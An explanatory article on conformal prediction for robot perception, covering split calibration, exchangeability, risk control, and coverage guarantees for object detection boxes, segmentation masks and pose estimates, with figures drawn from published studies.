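# Conformal prediction for robot perception and its loss of coverage under distribution shift

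## What does conformal prediction promise, and what does it assume?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a trained model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the truth with a probability chosen in advance. The set may be a list of labels for an image, an interval around an estimated distance, or a pedestrian's bounding box with a margin added. The method needs no access to a neural network's weights, no retraining, and no theory of how the network's errors arise. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) described an early form of it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) credits split conformal prediction, the variant that most people now use, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

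Such sets are useful in robotics because a network's own estimates of its uncertainty can be unreliable. Suppose a warehouse robot must decide how closely it may pass an object. Its network labels the object a pallet, with confidence 0.97, and estimates that it is 3.2 metres away. The confidence is usually a softmax score, one of a list of positive numbers that the network's last layer scales to add up to one. It looks like a probability, but 97 out of 100 such answers need not be right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) points out that the network may have overfitted its training data to any degree, and that its scores come with no guarantee of quality. A network that outputs a standard deviation along with its distance has a similar problem. Engineers commonly train such networks as if the errors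 followed a Gaussian distribution. If the errors don't, the standard deviation may be unreliable even with unlimited data.

What a motion planner can use is plainer: a number of centimetres that the distance error exceeds no more often than some stated rate.

### The split procedure

Split conformal prediction produces that number in five steps.

1. Train the model, then freeze it.
2. Collect a calibration set: n labelled examples that played no part in the training.
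3. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the true answer (larger is worse), and compute it for each calibration example.
4. Choose the miscoverage rate α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the truth. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For each new input, return every possible answer whose score is at or below the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

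Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers measure 99 true distances with a laser and compare them with the network's estimates, using the absolute error as the score. They accept a miss in one case out of ten, so α = 0.1 and k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the robot replaces "3.2 metres" with "between 3.08 and 3.32 metres", and it adds the same 12 centimetres on each side of every later estimate.

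The n + 1 in the formula keeps coverage, the probability that the set contains the truth, from falling below the target. With 100 calibration errors and a 90% target, the formula gives k = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91, so the threshold is the 91st smallest error. Using the 90th would reduce coverage to 90/101, or 89.1%. The correction matters more when there are fewer calibration examples. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer, which makes it useless. To avoid this, n must be at least (1 − α)/α, which means 9 labelled examples for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

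The coverage guarantee holds for any score, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure. Using the absolute error as the score gives intervals of the same width everywhere, which are wider than necessary close to the robot if the network errs mostly at long range. Dividing the error by an estimate of its typical size at each range gives narrow intervals nearby and wide ones far away. For labels, a common score is one minus the softmax value of the true class, and the prediction set is then every class whose softmax value is high enough.

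A single score can also cover several errors. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated robot that must, with at least 95% probability, come within 0.6 units of two target spots at two set times. Noisy sensors measure the positions of the spots. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, so a single threshold C covers both. Because C is a distance, unlike a softmax score, the planner can subtract it from 0.6 and look for a path that passes within 0.6 − C of each *sensed* position. If both sensor errors stay below C, the triangle inequality ensures that the robot also passes within 0.6 units of each true position.

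### Why the threshold works

The proof is short, and every problem that later arises on a robot comes from the failure of one step in it. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the true answer to the new input. Sₙ₊₁ is unknown when the robot is running, but the proof depends only on its rank among the scores. For simplicity, we assume that no two scores are equal.

1. The prediction set contains the truth exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold, because that is how the procedure builds the set.
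2. This happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. (A new score below the k-th smallest calibration score has at most k − 1 calibration scores beneath it; a new score above it has at least k.)
3. Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. *Exchangeability enters here, and nowhere else.*
4. So the probability that the set contains the truth is k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α.

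In the warehouse example, the coverage is exactly 90/100. In general, rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the target, so the sets are only slightly more conservative than the engineers asked for. Tied scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds.

None of the four lines refers to the network or the shape of its errors, so a poor network gets the same coverage as a good one, but with a larger threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise and the method returns a random set of labels large enough to contain the right one at the promised rate. That set is valid but useless, so coverage alone is no evidence that a perception system is good, and a reported coverage rate means little without the size of the sets.

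Line 3 requires the engineers to fix the score before they look at the calibration scores. They can't use training errors as calibration errors, because a network usually fits its training data better than new data, and the threshold would be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a less obvious mistake in their exercises. An engineer keeps whichever of two networks has the smaller error on the calibration set, then computes the threshold from that same set. The guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration examples helped choose the model and the new example did not. Choosing the model on separate data avoids the problem.

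The training data can come from almost anywhere, because the proof compares the new example only with the calibration examples. A network trained in simulation or on photographs from the internet can have a valid guarantee in the warehouse if the calibration examples come from there.

### Exchangeability

A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same when the variables are reordered. Someone who saw all the values but not their order would therefore have to consider every order equally likely. Line 3 follows because the last score is then no more likely than any other to be the largest.

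Most of statistics starts from a stronger assumption, that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each example comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but not every exchangeable sequence is i.i.d. For example, suppose two variables, each 0 or 1, take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The pair is exchangeable because swapping its entries doesn't change the probabilities. It is not independent because seeing a 0 first raises the chance of a 1 second from 1/2 to 3/4. In practice, this kind of dependence arises when drawing without replacement. If we shuffle 1,000 recorded warehouse images and draw 100 of them, each draw changes which images remain, yet every order of the 100 is equally likely.

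Errors are not exchangeable when, for example, dust settling on the robot's camera makes each distance error slightly larger than the one before. If the engineers calibrate on the first 99 errors and deploy on the 100th, the 100th is always the largest. The interval covers only errors ranked 90 or below, so it always misses the true distance. Coverage is 0% instead of the expected 90%, although the network and the formula have not changed. Real drift is milder and reduces coverage less, but it invalidates the same step of the proof.

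A standard coverage check would not reveal the dust. Because fresh labelled data are expensive, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend randomly splitting one pool of labelled examples into calibration and validation sets many times, then averaging the coverage. This is a sound test for mistakes in the code, but the random splits shuffle the data, which makes them exchangeable by construction. If the dusty camera's hundred errors were shuffled first, they would show coverage of about 90%. Coverage measured on random splits of a benchmark is therefore hardly any evidence of how the robot will do next month.

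### Marginal coverage, and the luck of one calibration set

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over all the inputs the robot might meet and all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Coverage can therefore be well below 90% on night images and above it on day images without violating the guarantee. Nearly all engineers have only one calibration set, and the coverage they get with it may differ from the average.

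Lindemann and colleagues explain that if the scores measure how a robot performs in a series of independent runs, the guarantee holds on average over the calibration runs and the new run together. It does not apply to one particular run once the calibration data have been collected. They therefore test their sensor bound in 500 trials, each with a fresh calibration set and a fresh test case. With calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, the bound held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of trials, against a target of 95%. With 500 trials, chance alone moves these figures by about one percentage point, so all three are in line with the theory. The smallest calibration set did no worse than the largest, and the theory predicts that on average it shouldn't do worse.

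Where size does matter is in how far one calibration set can stray from the average. Suppose now that the scores are i.i.d. with a continuous distribution, and call its cumulative distribution function F. Once the engineers have fixed their threshold, the true coverage from then on is F(threshold), the share of future scores that fall at or below it. Applying F to each calibration score turns the scores into n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. So the coverage is the k-th smallest of n uniform draws, and that quantity has a well-known distribution:

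coverage for one calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the mean coverage is 1 − α and the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For the 99 warehouse errors, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. A little under half of such calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give less than 85%. With 999 examples, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), the standard deviation falls to 0.95 points, and only about 2% of calibration sets give less than 88%. This is why Angelopoulos and Bates advise around 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail shows how often calibration sets give low coverage.

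Engineers who dislike those odds can buy better ones. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studied guarantees with two parameters, in which coverage reaches 1 − α for all but a fraction β of calibration sets. The simple recipe is to run the same procedure at a stricter miscoverage rate,

α − √(ln(1/β) / 2n).

For 99 examples and β = 0.05, the square root is 0.123, which is more than α = 0.1, so the recipe cannot be used. But it relies on a rather crude inequality, and Vovk also gives an exact version based on the binomial distribution. By that calculation, the warehouse engineers need only move from the 90th smallest error to the 95th. Coverage then falls below 90% for about 2.5% of calibration sets. This widens the interval around every distance, but that seems worthwhile for a robot that has a single calibration set and will use it for months.

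These results about the Beta distribution require i.i.d. data, while exchangeability is enough for the average coverage. For example, if we shuffle a fixed pool of 100 recorded errors, calibrate on 99 and test on the remaining one, the data are exchangeable and marginal coverage is exactly 90%. But because the pool is fixed, the 99 calibration errors determine the test error, so coverage given that calibration set is either 0 or 1. Adding calibration data doesn't narrow this spread if the pool is always just one error larger than the calibration set.

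### Bounding a loss instead of a miss

So far each case has been either a hit or a miss, but in many perception tasks errors come in degrees. A system that finds nine of the ten objects in a scene makes a smaller error than one that finds none. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from the probability of a miss to the expected value of a loss, such as the fraction of objects missed.

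The user first gives the model a dial, λ, that makes its output more cautious as it turns up, for instance by lowering the softmax value at which the system reports an object. Each calibration example i then has a loss Lᵢ(λ) at every setting. Two requirements fall on the loss. It must never exceed some known number B, and it must never rise as λ grows and the set gets larger. (There is also a technical continuity condition, and the most cautious setting must bring every loss down to α or less.) Write R̂(λ) for the average loss over the n calibration examples. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ for which

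(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the calibration and deployment examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new example is at most α.

Multiplying the formula by n + 1 shows that the calibration losses, plus one imaginary loss of the worst possible size B, must add up to no more than α(n + 1). The imaginary loss stands in for the new example, whose real loss is unknown. The proof resembles the one about ranks. If all n + 1 losses were known, we could choose the smallest λ at which their average is at most α, and by exchangeability the new example's expected loss at that λ would be at most α. Since B is never smaller than the real loss, the formula always picks a λ at least as large as that one. A larger λ cannot raise the loss, so the bound still holds. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the formula returns the same k-th smallest score as before.

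It also fixes the smallest usable calibration set. When losses are never negative, the left side cannot fall below B/(n + 1), so no setting of the dial can pass unless

n ≥ B/α − 1.

For a loss between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, the minimum is 9 calibration examples, the same as for ordinary prediction sets. A loss that can reach 10 needs 99 examples for the same α. Engineers who assign large losses to rare disasters must therefore either collect more data or accept a higher average loss.

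In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues took a network that lists which of the 80 kinds of object in the Microsoft COCO image collection appear in a photograph, and set a limit of 10% on the average fraction of kinds missed. They calibrated on 4,000 images and tested on 1,000, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The average fraction missed was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point between splits, so the prediction sets were barely more cautious than they had to be. But a network that averages 10% might miss one kind of object in ten in every crowded scene, or it might find everything in nine scenes and nothing in the tenth. These are not equally safe for a robot, and a designer who cares about the difference has to choose a loss function that reflects it.

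The requirement that the loss never rise is also restrictive. The fraction of objects missed satisfies it, since a longer list never misses more of them, but the fraction of reported objects that are false alarms does not, because a longer list may contain a larger share of mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise, the formula may give an expected loss arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This has little downside when the original loss rises only occasionally. When the original loss climbs steadily as the set grows, the replacement loss stays near its worst value at every setting, and there may be no usable λ.

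## How are object detectors and segmenters given error guarantees?

So far, the warehouse robot has estimated one distance to one object. An object detector instead proposes a list of rectangular boxes for each image. Each box has four coordinates, a confidence that it contains any object, and a softmax score for every class. Non-maximum suppression then deletes boxes that largely overlap a more confident one, and the engineers discard any remaining box whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

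Split conformal prediction requires one score for each calibration example, but a detector outputs a list of boxes, and it is not obvious how to score a list. The number of objects in a new image is unknown and may be zero. If the detector returns five boxes for four pallets, its output doesn't show which box belongs to which pallet, so engineers need a matching rule before they can measure any error. A correctly matched box can still be wrong on any of its four sides.

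Most matching rules use intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing of boxes, and engineers reject pairs whose IoU is below a cut-off such as 0.3 or 0.5.

### A margin around the box

The simplest guarantee applies to predicted boxes that have already been matched to true boxes. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, built one for railway signals, using images from the driver's position on 41 French lines. Each side of a box gets its own score, the number of pixels by which the true box extends beyond the predicted one on that side (negative if the true side lies inside). Adding the calibrated threshold to each side as a margin gives an enlarged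 box, which is the prediction set.

If the engineers calibrate each side at miscoverage rate α, each side holds with probability 1 − α, but the box holds only if all four sides do. The probability that at least one side fails is at most 4α, the sum of the four failure probabilities. The Bonferroni correction therefore calibrates each side at α/4. With α = 0.1 and 99 matched boxes, this raises the threshold for each side from the 90th smallest error to the 98th. It also raises the size of the smallest usable calibration set from 9 boxes to 39.

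This is wasteful when the sides tend to fail together, as they often do because a half-hidden object is hard to outline anywhere. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, set α = 0.1 for each coordinate, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. On KITTI, a dataset of driving images, whole-box coverage was 75%, between the roughly 66% (0.9⁴) expected if errors were independent and the 90% expected if they always coincided.

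One way to reduce the excess margin is to use the largest of the four errors as the only score and calibrate it at α, as in the earlier example with two position sensors. The railway study compared both versions at a target of 90% and measured how much they enlarged the boxes by "stretch", the square root of the ratio of the enlarged area to the original. With the DiffusionDet detector, the Bonferroni margins covered 96% of matched boxes at a stretch of 1.88, while the largest-error margins covered 92% at 1.53. However, using the largest error gives all four sides the same margin, even if the detector errs mostly at the top. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by comparing the ranks of the errors on each side rather than their sizes in pixels.

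An additive margin, which is a fixed number of pixels, also suits some objects better than others. Ten pixels on each side double the width of a distant signal that is 20 pixels wide, but add only a tenth to one that is 200 pixels wide. A multiplicative margin, which is a fraction of the predicted width or height, has the opposite problem. De Grancey and colleagues used additive margins in an earlier system for detecting pedestrians from a car because multiplicative ones became too large for people close to the camera. Neither kind was consistently better on the railway. A YOLOv5m detector retrained on signals had a stretch of 1.33 with additive margins and 1.35 with multiplicative ones, while an off-the-shelf DETR, a transformer-based detector, had 1.81 and 1.68.

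Engineers can also scale the margin by the network's estimate of its uncertainty. Ries and colleagues trained a detector to output a variance for each coordinate and divided each error by the matching standard deviation before calibrating. On KITTI, the average IoU between the enlarged box and the true one rose from 75.0% to 80.4%. Coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still well above the guaranteed 60%. Timans and colleagues used the disagreement within an ensemble of detectors for the same purpose. In their tests on the BDD100k driving images, fixed margins covered large objects much less often than the target, and scaled margins made coverage more even across object sizes. However, their method does not guarantee coverage for each object size.

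Detectors' uncertainty estimates are a poor substitute for calibration. On the COCO images, with a target of 90%, Timans and colleagues found that intervals taken directly from an ensemble of five detectors contained only 21% of the true boxes. Intervals from GaussianYOLO, a detector that estimates its own box uncertainty, contained 8%. These intervals have an inner and an outer edge for each side of the box. A robot should steer around the outer edge, and a robot arm can treat the region marked by the inner edge as part of the object.

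### Class sets first, then boxes

A margin that is large enough for people may be too small for trucks, so Timans and colleagues calibrate separately for each class. The guarantee then holds within each class, not just on average across all classes. But the robot must know an object's class to choose the margin, and the network may predict the wrong class, so they calibrate the labels before the boxes.

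The labels use the same softmax score as before, but each class has its own threshold, calibrated at a strict miscoverage rate of 0.01. The label set for a new object contains every class that passes its threshold. For each side of the box, the robot applies the largest margin among the classes in the set. If the set is {car, truck} and the left-hand margins are 9 pixels for cars and 15 for trucks, the left side moves out by 15 pixels. A truck that the network labels a car therefore still gets at least the truck margin, as long as "truck" is in the set.

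With miscoverage rates of 0.01 for the label and 0.1 for the box, Timans and colleagues give the combined coverage as at least 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%. This multiplication assumes that label errors and box errors are independent. Ries and colleagues doubt this, because distance, occlusion and poor image quality make both tasks harder, but they show that the bound still holds if the errors are positively related, as one would expect them to be. The independence assumption makes little difference at these rates, because adding the two miscoverage rates gives a guarantee of 89% without any assumption about dependence.

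A label threshold at 0.01 needs at least 99 examples of every class, so a class that seldom appears in the calibration images may have no usable threshold. Uncertain labels make the boxes larger. In tests on COCO, BDD100k and the Cityscapes street scenes, the label sets of Timans and colleagues had four classes or fewer on average, and the boxes met their coverage target and usually exceeded it. Using only the network's top label gave smaller boxes but missed the true class too often, while allowing for every class gave very wide boxes. Ries and colleagues built a similar two-step version for KITTI, where their detector picks the right class more than 99% of the time. Average IoU still fell from 75.0% to 68.5% with fixed margins, and from 80.4% to 76.7% with scaled ones. They did not try it on their other two datasets, where the network was less sure of its labels and the sets would have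 been larger.

### Objects that the detector never found

None of the guarantees so far cover objects that the detector missed. Their calibration scores come from matched boxes, so an object without a box doesn't affect the threshold. Timans and colleagues state this limit, and it also applies to the box margins in the railway study. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and its margins cover 90% of those 80. Then only 72 of the 100 pedestrians are inside an enlarged box, although the reported coverage of 90% is correct for the detected ones.

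The matching cut-off restricts the guarantee further. With a cut-off of 0.5, a pedestrian whose best predicted box has an IoU of 0.4 counts as missed, so the worst position errors never enter the calibration set. The guarantee therefore covers only detections that pass the cut-off, and the robot cannot identify these at run time because it does not have the true boxes.

The railway study shows how this can mislead engineers comparing detectors. The off-the-shelf YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision of the five detectors tested, at 0.23, and DiffusionDet had the highest, at 0.45. Average precision is a standard measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1. But YOLOv5m needed smaller margins than DiffusionDet, with a stretch of 1.35 against 1.53. It returned few boxes, but they were accurate, and a detector can get small margins by reporting only the easy objects.

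Andéol and colleagues therefore also calibrated by image. A calibration example is now a whole image with all its true boxes, found or not, and an object counts as covered if the enlarged boxes together contain it, so there is no need for matching. They compared three definitions of error, all at α = 0.1:

- an image fails if fewer than 75% of its true boxes lie entirely inside the enlarged boxes
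- the loss is the share of true boxes that are not entirely covered
- the loss is the average share of each true box's area that is not covered

The last two use conformal risk control, with the margin as the dial λ.

The ranking of the detectors reversed. No margin satisfied any of the three definitions for the off-the-shelf YOLOv5m and DETR, because both returned no box for too many images that contained signals, and a margin can only enlarge an existing box. The retrained YOLOv5m, which had a stretch of 1.33 when only matched boxes counted, needed a stretch of about 13 to cover whole boxes. DiffusionDet needed 3.2 with additive margins and 2.5 with multiplicative ones, or about 1.6 if covering most of each signal's area was enough. Under the strictest definition, even DiffusionDet needed boxes almost ten times as wide and as high as the originals.

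The true miss rate may be even higher because the team used a pretrained detector, set to a low confidence threshold, to select frames from the videos. They then marked all visible signals in those frames by hand, but signals in frames where the detector found nothing probably never entered the dataset. Engineers who want a guarantee about missed objects need calibration images selected without a detector.

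### Calibrating the confidence threshold as well

In the railway study the confidence threshold stayed at 0.3, so the margin alone had to make up for every missed signal. It is often more sensible to lower the threshold, since the detector may have proposed a box in the right place with too little confidence. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the threshold too, in a method called SeqCRC:

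1. Lower the confidence threshold until the detector keeps enough boxes. The strict loss is 1 whenever an image has fewer boxes than objects. A milder loss is the shortfall as a share of the objects.
2. Match each true object to its nearest remaining box. Several objects may share one box.
3. Widen the boxes until the loss for position is low enough.
4. Enlarge the label sets until the loss for class is low enough. This uses the same matches and can run in parallel with the widening.

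Setting the confidence threshold before the margin creates a statistical problem, because the calibration images, but not the new image, are used to set both. The same asymmetry invalidates the guarantee when an engineer uses the calibration set to choose a network.

SeqCRC handles this with two confidence thresholds. A threshold computed from all n + 1 images, including the new one, would treat every image alike, but engineers cannot compute it because the new image's true boxes are unknown. It must lie between two thresholds that they can compute. If they assume the new image will have no loss, they get a threshold that keeps fewer boxes, and if they assume the worst possible loss, they get one that keeps more. They calibrate the margin and the label sets using the threshold that keeps fewer boxes, then deploy the detector with the one that keeps more. As long as extra boxes never increase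 the loss, the margin is at least as large as it needs to be.

Extra boxes sometimes increase the loss, because a newly admitted box can become an object's nearest match yet fit it worse than the previous match did. Andéol and colleagues apply the repair already described for losses that can rise. They first discard all boxes with a confidence below 0.001 to keep the replacement loss from growing too large.

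They tested the method on COCO's validation images, using 2,500 for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The limits were α = 0.02 for the confidence step and 0.05 each for position and class, which add up to a joint limit of 0.1 on the larger of the position and class losses. With DETR, the strict counting loss was 0.019, with an average of 26.4 boxes kept per image, and the milder one was 0.018, with 18.9 boxes. When the position loss was the share of objects not fully covered, it was 0.049 at a stretch of 1.58. When it was the uncovered share of the area, it was 0.051 at a stretch of 1.06. The smallest label sets averaged 1.04 classes, also with a loss of 0.051. Both excesses over 0.05 are small enough to be chance. The joint loss was between 0.083 and 0.100 in these runs.

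These are the best results across many combinations of settings, and the smallest boxes and smallest label sets came from different combinations. Most of the difference comes from the rule that matches true objects to boxes. The table shows Andéol and colleagues' best results for each rule at the joint limit of 0.1.

| Rule for matching an object to a box | Stretch | Classes per label set |
|---|---|---|
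| Generalised IoU (overlap, extended to boxes that don't touch) | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Smallest margin needed to cover the object | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest softmax value for the true class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of margin and class | 1.40 | 8.7 |

COCO has 80 classes, so a set of 44 is useless to a robot. Matching by margin pairs an object with the best-placed box regardless of its label, so the label set must be very large to include the true class. Matching by class often picks a box elsewhere in the image, and that box must then grow until it reaches the object. The mixture is the only rule with tolerable results for both boxes and labels, though its label sets still average 8.7 classes per box, which is a lot. Doubling the joint limit to 0.2 reduces that average to 0.9. An average below one means that some boxes have no label, so the useful range of α seems to be narrow.

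The guarantee also requires calibration images that played no part in building the detector. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that their validation images may not meet this requirement. Developers commonly use validation images to choose between versions of a model. The test results cannot show whether this matters, because the test images come from the same validation set. If the detector does unusually well on that set, it does so on both the calibration half and the test half, so the measured losses would stay close to their limits and the extra errors would appear only on new images.

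SeqCRC accounts for missed objects by limiting the amount of occupied space left unmarked. Every true object enters the position loss, and an image that contains objects but has no boxes left gets the maximum loss. A missed pallet still counts as covered if the enlarged box of a neighbouring pallet reaches it. The counting loss ignores where the boxes are, so three boxes on one pallet can make up for two pallets with none. This may be enough for a planner that keeps out of every enlarged box, but not for a robot that has to count people or follow each of them.

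The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. Lowering the confidence threshold can increase or reduce the share of false boxes, and the replacement loss is then usually too large at every setting to be useful. In one test image, the detector drew a box around each of two zebras and a third, larger box around the pair. The guarantee does not count the extra box as an error, although a robot might have to drive around it. The confidence threshold also depends on the calibration images, so one set using images from clear weather may be too high in fog.

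### From boxes to masks

A segmenter assigns a class to every pixel, producing a mask. Unlike a detector, it has no boxes to match, but it can be wrong in far more ways. Requiring the prediction set to contain the entire true mask is impractical. When Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024) counted any uncovered pixel as a failure in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, the prediction sets for almost every pixel included almost every class. A more realistic goal is to limit the share of an object's pixels that the mask misses, as conformal risk control does.

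Suppose a segmenter gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for belonging to an obstacle, and the mask contains all pixels with a score of at least 1 − λ. As λ rises, the mask can only gain pixels, so the share of obstacle pixels it misses cannot increase. This share is the loss, and because it also lies between 0 and 1, it meets the requirements of the formula without modification.

In an early medical demonstration, *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues pooled five public collections of images of polyps, growths on the wall of the gut, and applied the method to a network called PraNet. They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.1, tested on the other 781, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The masks missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits. In theory, the average for a loss like this one lies between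 9.8% and 10%, so the method used nearly all of the permitted error. Because the splits were random, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a different hospital or camera.

Engineers can also keep the score threshold fixed and grow the mask by adding a border λ pixels wide around every marked region. The share of missed pixels again cannot rise with λ, so the same formula applies. Growing the mask helps when the segmenter finds an obstacle but draws its edge in the wrong place, and a planner can easily interpret the border as a distance in the image. Growing does little for an obstacle that the segmenter missed altogether, and an empty mask stays empty at any border width. Lowering the score threshold can reveal a missed obstacle wherever the scores are slightly raised, but it may also cause false alarms across the floor.

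In both methods, each calibration example is a whole image. The pixels of one image share the same lighting, lens and scene, and if glare hides one pixel of a forklift, it probably hides the pixels around it. Exchanging a few pixels between two images would produce combinations that no camera records, so pooled pixels are not exchangeable, although whole images can be. With n = 20 and B = 1, the correction B/(n + 1) in the formula is 0.048, almost half of an α of 0.1. Twenty labelled images of 1280 × 720 pixels contain more than 18 million pixels, so counting each pixel as an example would shrink the correction to nearly nothing and make the guarantee look far more secure than twenty images allow. The box margins have a milder form of this problem, since Timans and colleagues treat each matched object as a separate example even if a dozen of them share one street scene.

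### Masks with several classes

Robots usually need to distinguish several kinds of surface and object. Mossina and colleagues assign each pixel a set of labels, which contains the most likely class and any other class whose softmax value is at least 1 − λ. In a street scene, a pixel in the middle of the road might get only "road", while one at the kerb gets "road" and "pavement". They display the number of labels per pixel as a heat map, which shows engineers where the segmenter is unsure.

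The choice of loss strongly affects the size of the label sets. One loss counts an image as a failure if fewer than a chosen share of its pixels, say 90%, have the true class in their label sets, so 89.9% coverage is as bad as zero. Another loss is the share of uncovered pixels, which gives much smaller label sets. Mossina and colleagues warn that the user must fix α before looking at the calibration data, and suggest using one calibration set for exploring and another for setting the final threshold.

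The smoother loss can leave small objects almost unprotected, which matters for robots. A distant pedestrian who occupies 500 pixels makes up about 0.05% of a 1280 × 720 image. If the loss is the uncovered share of all pixels, missing that pedestrian completely adds only about 0.05% to it, so a limit of 10%, or even 1%, offers the pedestrian hardly any protection. The polyp loss protects small objects better because it divides by the size of the object rather than the image. Mossina and colleagues note that users can also give some pixels more weight, for instance by counting the background less.

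COPPOL (2026) feeds calibrated masks, in the form of hazard maps, to a navigation policy, the component that chooses the robot's movements. Conformal risk control can limit the average share of hazardous ground that such a map leaves unmarked. That share is not the same as the probability that the robot drives into an unmarked hazard, because the robot crosses only a narrow strip of the map, and the policy chooses which one.

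### What an average over images hides

Conformal risk control limits the average loss over images, but the loss can still vary widely between images. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, point out that under the standard method some images have very high miss rates while others have rates near zero.

Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, measured how much losses vary between groups of images. They used 400 calibration images, 100 test images, α = 0.1 and 1,000 random splits. On polyp images, the overall loss was 0.083, below the limit of 0.1. When they grouped the images by polyp size, the worst group had a loss of 0.249 according to their results table, though their text gives 0.319. The failures were among the larger polyps, which are rare enough to have little effect on the average. They also grouped Cityscapes images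 by the proportion of road in each, reasoning that scenes with little road contain more cars, buses and other objects. The overall loss was 0.096, and the worst group had a loss of 0.187.

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each group. This brought the worst group down to 0.098 on the polyps and 0.102 on Cityscapes, but some Cityscapes groups had few calibration images, and the predicted regions grew to an average of about 50 times their true size, compared with about 3 times with a single threshold for all images. The groups also depend on the true mask, which a robot doesn't have when it must choose the threshold. Timans and colleagues solved the same problem for object classes by allowing for every class in the label set, but a robot would need something similar for the size of an obstacle or the amount of road.

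Combes and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps one threshold but gives more weight to errors in rare or important groups. The worst loss was 0.117 on the polyps and 0.101 on Cityscapes, with predicted regions about 7 times too large on the street scenes. The polyp figure can exceed 0.1 because the guarantee covers the weighted average of the groups, not each group alone. Weighting also requires more calibration data. Very large polyps made up 5% of the images and received 65% of the weight, so an error on one of them had a weight of 13, and the largest possible loss B rose to about 13. With 400 calibration images, B/(n + 1) is then 0.032, which takes up almost a third of the permitted loss even if the segmenter makes no errors.

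Luo and Zhou instead let the cut-off vary from image to image. They add up the predicted probabilities of all the pixels in an image, then keep the smallest set of pixels that holds a given share of that total. Conformal calibration sets the share. If the segmenter gives an obstacle only low scores, the cut-off for that image falls, and no one has to define groups in advance. The method needs probabilities that are roughly right, so they first correct them on a separate set of images. In their polyp experiments, the miss rate stayed within its limit on average and varied less across images than under the standard method. An obstacle that the segmenter gives zero probability adds nothing to the total, so it does not lower the cut-off.

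## How is an error bound put on an object's estimated pose?

Boxes and masks locate an object in the image, but to pick up a mug, a robot arm needs the mug's position in the room and the direction its handle points. An object's position and orientation make up its pose. The position is a translation t, with three numbers, and the orientation is usually written as a 3 × 3 rotation matrix R. The nine entries of R must satisfy equations that keep the object rigid, so R has only three degrees of freedom.

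A common way to estimate a pose from a single photograph uses keypoints, a few fixed spots on a 3D model of the object, such as the tip of a toy duck's beak. A network finds these spots in the image. A solver then calculates where the keypoints would appear under different poses, which is called reprojection, and looks for the pose that puts them closest to the detected spots. This gives one pose, with no indication of how wrong it might be. Engineers can derive an uncertainty by assuming that the keypoint errors are Gaussian, but Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *CLOSURE* that errors from real keypoint networks fail almost every statistical test for a Gaussian distribution.

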